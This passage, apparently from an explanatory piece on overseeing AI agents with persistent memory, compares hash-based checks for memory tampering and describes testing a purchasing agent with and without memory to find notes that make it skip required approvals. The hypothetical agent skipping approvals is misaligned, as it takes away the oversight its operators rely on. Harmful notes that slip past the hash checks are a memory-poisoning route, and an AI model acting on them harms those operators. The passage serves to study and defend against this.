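| The same, and memory as the agent last recorded it | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |

The third arrangement is probably the best of these because it gives few false alarms and catches direct tampering. But whatever is hashed, hashing cannot distinguish a harmful note from a useful one if the agent saved both in the normal way, so the operator has to check what effect the notes have.

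One way to check whether an agent's memory has changed its behavior is to run it every week on the same 200 purchasing decisions, once with its current memory and once with none. If it skips a required approval in two cases without its memory and in 14 with it, the notes are the likely cause. The operator can then use the log to verify that saved copies of the memory are genuine, and test those copies to find when the behavior changed. The operator could search 1,024 notes in about ten rounds by testing the copy from halfway through the agent's history, then the copy from halfway through whichever half contains the change, and so on. This works best when one note is responsible. If the agent stopped asking for approval because of dozens of accurate notes, the search may find only the last of them.
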